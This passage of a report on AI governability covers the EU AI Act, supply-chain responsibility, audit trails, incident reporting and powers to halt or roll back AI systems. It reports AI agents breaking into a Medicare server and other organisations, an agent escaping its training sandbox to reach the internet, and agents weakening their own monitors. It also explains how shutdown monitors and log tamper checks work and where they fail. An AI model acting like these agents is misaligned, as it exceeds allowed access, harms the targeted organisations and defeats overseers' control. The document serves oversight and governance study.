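- Entitlement: ownership, a contract or the law gives it the right to decide.
- Reach: it can act on the system, or on whoever operates it.
- Timing: its decision takes effect soon enough to matter.

Whether a system is governable depends on which authority is governing it, so anyone who calls a system governable should also name the authority. The table applies the conditions to the faulty update, and the times in it are rough guesses.

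| Authority | Can it learn of the fault? | What may it decide? | Can it reach the model? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the second lab) | If it tests for dosing errors or a customer complains | Anything about its own model | Yes, it can restore the old weights | Hours |
| Deployer (the hospital group) | If doctors notice missed errors | Whether to keep using the model | No, it can only stop sending letters | Minutes |
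| Regulator | Usually after someone reports it | Whatever its legal powers allow | Only through orders to the companies | Weeks or months |
| Court | When someone sues | The case before it | Only through orders to the parties | Often years |

The hospital group can therefore govern the checking model if the purpose is to stop using it, but not if the purpose is, for example, to go back to last week's version.

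### The military definitions

Defence policy uses "governable" more narrowly. It is the last of five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. The principle calls for AI that people can use as intended, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO adopted almost the same wording in 2021, but added "appropriate human-machine interaction" and treated switching a system off as one possible step among others.

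NATO still endorses its version. It set up a review board in 2022 to help members apply the principles, and its revised AI strategy lists governability again. The status of the American principle is less clear. The department, now calling itself the Department of War, still has the 2020 announcement on its website, but that is weak evidence that officials apply the principle when they buy AI.

These definitions suit an organisation that commands both the system and the people who run it. In a supply chain, the person who notices a fault may work for a different company from the person who can fix it, so the definition has to include how far authority over the system extends into other companies.

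Governability also has to cover behaviour that someone intended. If the second lab switched to a cheaper model, the model would be doing what the lab wanted, but the hospital group might still need to reverse the change. Turning the system off would be a poor remedy if the wards had come to rely on its checks.

### Governance, compliance, control and accountability

Governance is an activity, such as writing policies and holding meetings. An organization can do it without the model being governable by that organization. For example, the hospital group's AI committee could meet every month and never learn that the lab has changed the model's weights.

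Governability differs from compliance, which means following the rules that exist now. A system can comply with all of them and still be impossible to change when a new danger appears. It can also be governable while breaking a rule, provided the responsible authority can discover the breach and correct it.

Technical controllability means that someone can change the system. The second lab's engineers can, but that does not help the hospital group if they can refuse its requests. Accountability after the fact means that someone has to explain the harm or pay for it. A court might award a patient compensation two years after a dosing error, by which time thousands more letters have gone through the same faulty check.

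### What the EU AI Act covers now

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to give public authorities these powers, but its duties take effect on different dates. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty or power | Start date | In force in early December 2026? |
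|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes |
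| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | No |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | No |

A Commission spokesman told reporters in September that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That fairly describes the rules for general-purpose models, but not the whole Act.

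If the second lab's model counts as general-purpose, those rules already require the lab to document it and give certain information to companies that build on it, such as the hospital's vendor. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for these companies to report a model provider that breaks the rules.

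The high-risk duties may not apply to the assistant. They would apply if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification, but a tool that only drafts letters might not count as one. Even if it did, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

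### Powers to learn

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its main powers are to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

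The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests to the two companies about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Without the power to demand more, it would have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

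Its power to act on what it learns is less certain. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the powers extend. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which could give a company a defence if its agent escaped from a test of an unreleased model. A formal case would help settle the question. In *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the first case could open in December or January.

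Staffing is another limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments promise the AI Office "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

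An authority can also learn a good deal without a law written for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, used its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October and had reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

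These demands give the FTC information but do not require any company to change its models. To force a change, the agency would normally have to bring a case or negotiate a settlement, and it would have to show that a company had treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A model can be dangerous even if the company has done neither. Still, Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models, so the power to demand information may influence a company before the agency issues any order.

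### "The law covers it, so it is governable"

A law can give an authority the right to make decisions about an AI system and sometimes a way to get information about it. Officials and companies sometimes cite such a law in response to worries about a system, but this response is adequate only if the authority can also act on the system in time. Four cases show how often it cannot.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in January 2026. People install it on their own computers and connect it to a model of their choice, so no single company operates all the copies. Ordinary laws on hacking and privacy apply to everyone who uses it, but each owner can govern only their own copy, and nobody can govern all of them. A regulator could order the project's developers to change the next release, but the copies already installed would keep running unchanged. A hosted-model provider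 could refuse requests from OpenClaw, which might stop many copies at once, but their owners could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.

A hosted model's provider may answer to another state. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. But suppose the second lab has no European offices and ignores an order to fix the dosing fault. The AI Office cannot send inspectors into the lab's building, because its powers of entry stop at the EU's borders. It could fine the lab or restrict access to the European market. Restricting access would protect patients from the faulty checks, but it would leave the hospital with no checks and would not repair the model. The lab's own government might also forbid it to cooperate.

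A company can revoke its own promises. Anthropic had committed to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision in November. While the commitment stood, nobody outside the company had the right to enforce a pause. Consumer law applies to public promises, and the FTC could pursue a company that secretly broke one. But it is much harder to accuse a company of deception when it openly announces a new policy.

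The hospital group, for example, deploys a supplier's model that it cannot alter. A law could make the group responsible for supervising the assistant, but the group could still only complain about the faulty update or stop using the model. The law would then impose a duty that the group lacks the means to carry out fully.

### How responsibility gets lost between suppliers

When several organisations each control part of a system, none of them may be answerable for what it does, a problem that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls "diffused responsibility". For example, a supplier's update can introduce errors into a deployer's product without the deployer knowing or being able to reverse the update. The deployer then blames the update, and the supplier blames how the deployer integrated the model.

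A hypothetical hospital illustrates the problem. One company's model transcribes doctors' speech into patient records, and another's reads the records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at transcribing certain medical terms in certain accents. The sepsis model now receives faulty records and underestimates some patients' risk. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product, although its maker has changed nothing and may not know the transcription company exists.

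A hospital that switched to a different sepsis model might have the same trouble, because the new model would read the same faulty records. To fix the cause, someone would have to trace the errors back through the records system to the transcription update. The company that runs the records system is best placed to do this, but it has little reason to volunteer, since an investigation might show that it was partly at fault.

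Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to such a harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it from happening again. Each response must be possible, and the parties must either agree to it or be compelled to carry it out. A single company that owned every component could correct the fault more easily, but it could also hide the cause and blame the hospital. With many independent companies, the hospital would have more choice of supplier but would be less likely to find out which one caused the fault. In either case, the hospital could govern the system only if suppliers had some duty to share information.

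Public authorities can also divide responsibility. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. An investigation of one bad discharge letter could therefore involve the AI Office for the second lab's model and a national authority for the vendor's assistant. If a national authority suspects that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

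### What contracts can and cannot pass on

Contracts can provide some of the missing powers. The hospital group could require the second lab to give notice before each update, keep the previous version available for six months and report serious faults within a day. The first two terms would have let the group test the faulty update in advance and stay on the old version.

The lab may refuse. Hopkins and colleagues warn that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms disclaiming responsibility, and that customers with few alternatives have little power to object. A large hospital group, or several buying together, would have a better chance of getting the lab to agree than a single clinic would.

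A contract also generally binds only the parties that signed it. The vendor can promise to repair its own fine-tuned model, but it cannot promise that the unrelated publisher will correct a fault in the compressed one. The publisher has agreed to nothing beyond the licence, and open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties. The vendor could instead promise to repair or replace the compressed model at its own expense, which is realistic because it has a copy of the weights. It could promise much less if the faulty component were a hosted model.

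Contracts can move the cost of a failure more easily than the duty to prevent it. Even if the vendor agrees to pay any damages the hospital owes, the hospital still has to answer to its patients and regulators. It can also recover only as much as the vendor can afford to pay.

The AI Act will eventually require some of these terms. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's July amendments allow fines for breaking this rule, but Article 25 is one of the postponed duties, so nobody can be fined under it before December 2027.

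### Governable by an abusive authority

A regulator could abuse the powers that let it correct a model. A government that could see every discharge letter and order changes within an hour could search them for patients who had illegal abortions, or make the assistant omit injuries that police caused. OpenClaw has no central operator, which makes it hard to regulate but could protect a dissident whose government wants to shut the agent down.

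One reply is that an authority needs the right to decide, and the law can limit that right. Under the AI Act, for example, the AI Office must get a court's permission for an inspection where national law requires it, may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and must publish its decisions on breaches. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the Office's fines.

These limits help only where courts are independent, because an abusive government can rewrite the law that restrains it. They are also weaker than they appear, because a national judge can check that an inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot review whether it is necessary.

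A stronger safeguard is to divide the powers so that no authority can both read and change everything. The hospital could have the power to stop the assistant, while a regulator that wanted the model changed would have to issue a public order to the lab. An abusive official would then need the cooperation of people who might refuse or warn others. But an honest regulator would need their cooperation too, so patients would be exposed to the dosing fault for longer if the hospital did not stop the assistant.

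## Audit trails and incident reports

If a patient receives the wrong dose, an investigator needs a record of what the assistant did, because the doctor may not remember one letter among thousands. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system and its operators did, kept so that others can reconstruct events. It covers what happened when the hospital used the assistant's files, while provenance records cover where those files came from.

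### What an entry must contain

The table shows an entry for one letter, with invented details. An investigator should be able to follow it without asking the vendor.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, started 14:32, sent 14:36 |
| Agent | Discharge assistant, ward 6 |
| Principal (whoever the agent acts for) | Dr Okafor, who asked for the letter |
| Versions | Drafting model 2.3, prompt template 14, checking model unknown (product name only) |
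| Settings | Hash of the configuration file |
| Inputs | Location and hash of the patient's record as the assistant read it |
| Tools called | Drug database: two drugs looked up, one interaction warning returned |
| Approval | Dr Okafor, 14:35, for the letter with hash 7c3a… |
| Outcome | Sent to the family doctor |
| Previous entry | Hash 11ab… |

The entry has to name both the agent and the principal. If it named only Dr Okafor, nobody could tell whether she or the software had looked up the drugs. The approval includes the letter's hash, so an investigator can tell whether anyone changed the text after she read it. The input needs a hash too, because a nurse may update the patient's record the next day.

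In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) recommend keeping everything the agent's software can record, including prompts, the model's written reasoning and the results of every tool call. The written reasoning can help an investigator, but it may not accurately explain why the model gave its answer.

### Detecting later changes

An employee who made a mistake might be tempted to edit the log. A method called hash chaining makes such edits detectable:

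1. The logging software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It includes that hash in the second entry, then calculates the second entry's hash.
3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
4. Once an hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as a public log, which stores it with the time.
5. An investigator later recalculates the chain and compares it with the outside party's copy.

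Suppose someone changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" in the second entry. That entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the third entry. They could update the third entry, but that would change its hash too, so they would have to update every later entry as well. A computer can rebuild a whole chain in seconds, so the chain alone offers little protection against whoever runs the log. But the rebuilt chain would not match the hashes the outside party already holds. An employee could still rewrite or delete the newest entries before the software sends the next hash.

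Hash chaining reveals changes to what the software wrote, but not events the software never logged or entries that were false from the start. If the assistant records that a doctor approved a letter when nobody did, the false entry will still pass the hash check.

Investigators need a second source to find such errors. For example, the hospital's mail server keeps its own list of letters sent, and a letter on that list but not in the audit trail is a warning sign. AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them, so the hospital should keep the logs and their signing key where the assistant cannot access them.

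### Tying approvals and evidence to actions

An approval is useful evidence only if it applies to what the agent did. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) addresses the problem that software can express the same action in many ways. For example, a programmer can publish code with a direct command or put the same command inside another program. A rule that matches the exact text of the direct command will miss the second version.

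CAVA (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation) translates each agent action into a standard description, with fields such as the tool, the operation, its target and whether the action is reversible. It then hashes the description, and a person's approval applies only to that hash. If the agent changes the target after the approval, the hash changes and the approval no longer counts.

Wang tested the design on 96 scenarios in each of four software settings, for 384 variants in total. The design scored a perfect 1.0 on all nine measures, while a rule that compared the literal text scored zero on seven of them. Some of those zeros were inevitable because the rule produces no receipts to check for tampering. Several measures also rest on very few cases, including only six for recognising risky patterns. Wang's company sells a fuller version of the system, whose production software is not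 in the public test. Wang also warns against treating the scores as a general result.

The hospital would also have to choose the fields carefully, because CAVA's standard description is deliberately short. If it recorded only "send letter to family doctor", Dr Okafor's approval would still be valid after someone changed the dose in the letter. The description would need to include the letter's hash.

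Dr Okafor could also approve a letter without checking the dose. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would require independent evidence before a high-risk action. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central hub gives it a random identifier for that request.
2. The agent asks separate services to confirm the patient's details, the absence of a dangerous drug interaction and the prescriber's licence.
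3. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse the answer for another patient or keep it for next week.
4. The hub checks that every answer is present, genuine and current, and applies a fixed rule to them.
5. If the rule permits the prescription, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

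The agent never has general permission to prescribe. An outsider can later recheck the signatures and reapply the rule. But a service can sign a wrong answer, and a drug interaction may be discovered after the check but before the prescription. The agent could also pursue a harmful goal through several steps that each pass the checks. The extra checks take time, so they suit dangerous prescriptions better than routine letters. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working prototype but no test results.

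Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, start instead from an agent's finished work, such as a change to a program or a customer's support case. For each piece of work, their design produces a signed statement that lists the hash of every session log that contributed to it. A separate gate blocks the work if the statement is missing or a log has changed. If someone later discovers that a tool was compromised, investigators can search for every session that used it and find the results it affected. Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of the system but have not reported on it in use.

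The same design could connect each discharge letter to the sessions that produced it. The format has an optional field for the model that actually answered, as distinct from the model requested. The hospital would need to make that field mandatory to discover a silent update.

### Finding which component changed

Ordinary software often fails with an error message, but an AI system can get worse while still producing fluent answers at normal speed. Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "observability gap" for the difficulty of noticing this decline and finding its cause.

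Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system that starts giving worse answers after three changes in two weeks. Its operators updated the software that searches its documents, tightened a safety filter and edited the model's standing instructions. The dashboards show nothing wrong, so the team may learn of the problem only when users complain, and even then it cannot tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with the versions of the model, instructions, document index, filter and settings that produced it. They also want software that detects shifts in the answers, such as more frequent refusals, and compares their timing with the list of changes.

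Suppose the vendor gives the assistant a new prompt on half the wards while the second lab gradually moves requests to a new checking model. Doctors then review 20,000 letters and find these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Checking model | Letters | Dosing errors that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5,000 | 5 |
| New | Old | 5,000 | 6 |
| Old | New | 5,000 | 31 |
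| New | New | 5,000 | 29 |

The new checking model is the likely cause. Without the tags, the hospital would know only that doctors had found 71 missed errors, and might waste weeks rewriting the prompt.

Tags are less helpful if both changes reach every ward on the same night, because no letter will reflect only one of them. The hospital would then have to run old letters through each combination, which it can do only if the lab still offers the old model. The lab also has to supply the version in the first place. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that tested GPT-4 twice in 2023, three months apart, on whether numbers were prime. The model was right 84% of the time in the first test but only 51% in the second. Customers had no public list of changes and no way to select the earlier version.

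### Who must keep logs

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. As Kainan and Hershman explain, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties are among those postponed for high-risk systems, so they will start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they may never apply to the hospital's assistant.

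The Act does not define a format for an agent's log, so a provider could comply with a log that omits some of the details in Dr Okafor's entry.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, and neither requires a hospital to log its use of those models. Until the European duties start, the hospital's best source of logging rules is its own contracts.

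### Who must report incidents

The same laws also require some companies to report serious incidents to public authorities.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
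| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Article 73, as reproduced on the website springlex, lets a company send an incomplete report first and complete it later. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer that cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, takes over the provider's duties. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For incidents that take longer to resolve, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has the same schedule.

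*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, but the duty to keep logs starts at least sixteen months later. A provider may therefore have to explain an incident before it has to keep the records needed to explain it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent inside OpenAI broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

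Someone at OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

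| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August, at the latest, to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days later. The prime minister criticised the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

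The breach was one of several reported incidents. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes unauthorised access to four Australian agencies in June. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

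OpenAI's records let it find the Medicare breach months later, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but nobody had checked the relevant record in time. The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't shorten that delay. It may even give companies a reason to check their logs less often.

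The incident laws might not have helped Services Australia either. California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the breach probably fell outside it. None of the four rules in the earlier table requires a developer whose agent breaks into an organisation's systems to warn that organisation. Services Australia needed that warning more urgently than any regulator did, because it had a weakness to repair.

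OpenAI has since begun publishing incidents voluntarily. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the six incidents OpenAI disclosed as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The company rated two of the new incidents critical, but it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

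Publishing these cases is better than hiding them, but the count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks.

### Measuring an audit trail

Three measurements would show the hospital how well its audit trail works.

The hospital could calculate the share of actions logged by comparing the log with an independent count. If the mail server sent 10,000 letters and the log has entries for 9,940, the share is 99.4%. The hospital should still investigate the missing 60, because a fault or an attacker may have removed the entries that matter. This comparison will miss actions that leave no trace outside the log.

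To measure the share of events that an outsider can reconstruct, the hospital could pick 200 letters at random from the mail server's list and give an outside auditor only the audit trail. The auditor would try to establish who requested each letter, which versions produced it, who approved it and what happened to it. If the auditor succeeds with 170, the share is 85%, give or take about five percentage points. The hospital should not pick the letters from the audit trail, because that would leave out every letter the trail had missed.

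No published study appears to have measured either share for an AI system in use. Such measurements would make the designs by Wang, Salfeld-Nebgen, and Kainan and Hershman much easier to compare.

iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days between noticing the Medicare breach and sending the email looks less unusual by comparison, although OpenAI was notifying the victim rather than a regulator.

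A useful measure of delay would start at the event and report the time to discovery separately. OpenAI's total delay was 83 days. Counting only from the date by which it had documented the breach would leave out almost two-thirds of that time.

### The privacy objection

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every letter may contain thousands of patients' medical histories. Hackers could steal this extra copy, and managers could use the log to monitor how quickly each doctor approves letters. A tamper-evident log also seems to conflict with a patient's right, in some circumstances, to have personal data deleted.

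The hospital can avoid much of this by keeping the patient's record in its own protected system and putting only a hash of it in the chain. It could later delete the record without breaking the chain. Wang's design similarly lets a company give outsiders hashes of its receipts without revealing what the agent did.

However, a hash does not always hide the text it was made from. If a field can contain only one of 500 drug names, anyone can hash all 500 and see which one matches. The software should therefore add a long secret random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

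Kainan and Hershman argue that signed evidence is especially useful when a company has to delete logs for privacy reasons, because the evidence retains its information. This is also a weakness, because their format has room for a written summary of the work, and if the summary names a patient, for example, that personal data survives the deletion. If the summary omits everything personal, an investigator may be unable to find out why the patient's dose was wrong.

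The objection is strongest against keeping full prompts and medical text indefinitely, and much weaker against keeping version tags, which contain no patient data and are enough to trace many faults. The hospital could keep the tags for years and the full text for a shorter, fixed period. Choosing that period is difficult because a patient may not discover an error or bring a claim until long after the Act's six-month minimum.

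## Powers to stop, withdraw and correct, and how to measure governability

If the hospital group finds that the second lab's new checking model misses misplaced decimal points, it will want someone to shut the model down. That could mean halting a running job, suspending access to the model, rolling back to an earlier version, recalling copies that other people hold, or repairing the harm already done.

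| Intervention | Who can order it | How it reaches the system | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a running job | Whoever operates the computers | Software refuses the job's next request or ends the program | The switch fails, or the job has already done the damage |
| Suspend access | The provider, the deployer or a regulator | The provider blocks customers, or the deployer stops sending requests | Users move to another model or another copy |
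| Roll back | Whoever controls the version | Engineers reload a stored version and its settings | Nobody kept the old version, or other parts no longer fit it |
| Recall copies | The publisher, or a regulator acting through the publisher | Notices, updates and removal from download sites | Nobody knows who has copies, or the owners ignore the notice |
| Repair harm | Whoever caused it, sometimes under a court order | People correct records, warn those affected and pay compensation | The records are missing, or the harm is permanent |

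No party in the hospital's chain can do all five. Even if the lab rolled back the checking model, doctors would have to do most of the repair, including finding the patients whose letters gave wrong doses.

### Halting a running job

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

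| Event | Time since the agent's first successful question |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software raises an alert | About 12 minutes |
| A member of staff acknowledges the alert | About 15 minutes |
| Staff end the training run by hand | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Responders also had to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert about it was false (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). If this rule covered the run, they missed the limit by about two hours.

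In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious enough problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
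4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay, which arises because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. 凤凰网 reports that this protection covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company is extending it to others.

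Refusing by default is sensible in research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time, but in a hospital it would leave doctors without the checks they were relying on.

The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. If Control Room had worked perfectly in September and staff had given the order as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would still have been online for almost 16 minutes. That is about a tenth of the actual time, but nearly all of it would have passed before the order. Control Room also stops only the model's output, so a program that the agent had already started on someone else's computer could keep running.

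American politicians disagree about who should be able to order a shutdown. Stan describes two bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked the second bill in September. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

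The regular checks may be the most valuable part of California's order, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when the company needed it. But experts doubt that a switch is enough. Large models run in data centres around the world, and the developer may not control all of them. Engineers also design these centres so that no single failure stops the service.

### Suspending an activity

A halt ends one job, while a suspension also prevents new ones from starting. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was almost half over before the public heard of it, because OpenAI didn't publish its report on the incident until 25 September.

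TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that, before resuming work, OpenAI had to confirm that its fixes worked and do more testing in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. The company abandoned the model involved in the incident and planned a new training run. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

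This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI ordered both pauses itself, and it alone decided when it had met the conditions for ending them. The pauses show that the company could govern its own training, but not that anyone else could govern that training.

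On 11 November 2026, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States, although California's order applied only in that state.

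The authorities in California met all four conditions for governability. They knew what had happened, had the right to restrict Waymo's cars, could reach the whole fleet through one company, and could act before anyone was hurt. The restriction was also narrow enough to be tolerable. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A hospital could similarly suspend the assistant only for patients on the most dangerous drugs.

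By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Under American law, a vehicle recall is a formal notice of a safety defect that the manufacturer must remedy, often with a software update. A recalled car may therefore stay on the road with its defect for some time, and until a remedy exists, only limiting the car's use can protect the public.

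### Rolling back

Rolling back works best when a failure is obvious and one company controls both versions. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty change to the code that manages its computers. The faulty code was in place for 55 minutes before engineers restored the old version, and one model was unreliable for about 20 of those minutes. The engineers had the old version, and they could see from failed requests that something was wrong.

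A hospital that depends on a hosted model may have neither advantage. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that customers usually adjust their prompts, filters and test thresholds to one version of the model, so an unannounced update leaves them with settings that nobody has tested on the new version.

Even a customer who has every old component can restore the wrong combination. For example, an assistant may search the hospital's drug guidelines with an index that a separate model builds by turning each passage into a list of numbers. If engineers restore an older version of that model but keep the newer index, the numbers it produces for a query no longer correspond to those in the index, and the search returns irrelevant passages without an error message.

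Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for the whole system, similar to the lists of exact package versions that protected some LiteLLM users. It would list each component's version and which components have to match, so that software could reject a bad combination. The lock file would help the vendor with the parts it stores. For a hosted model, it would record only the version the customer wants, because the provider controls which version runs. The paper therefore recommends contracts that commit providers to particular versions, and cryptographic evidence of which version they are running.

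### Recalling copies: the case of LAION-5B

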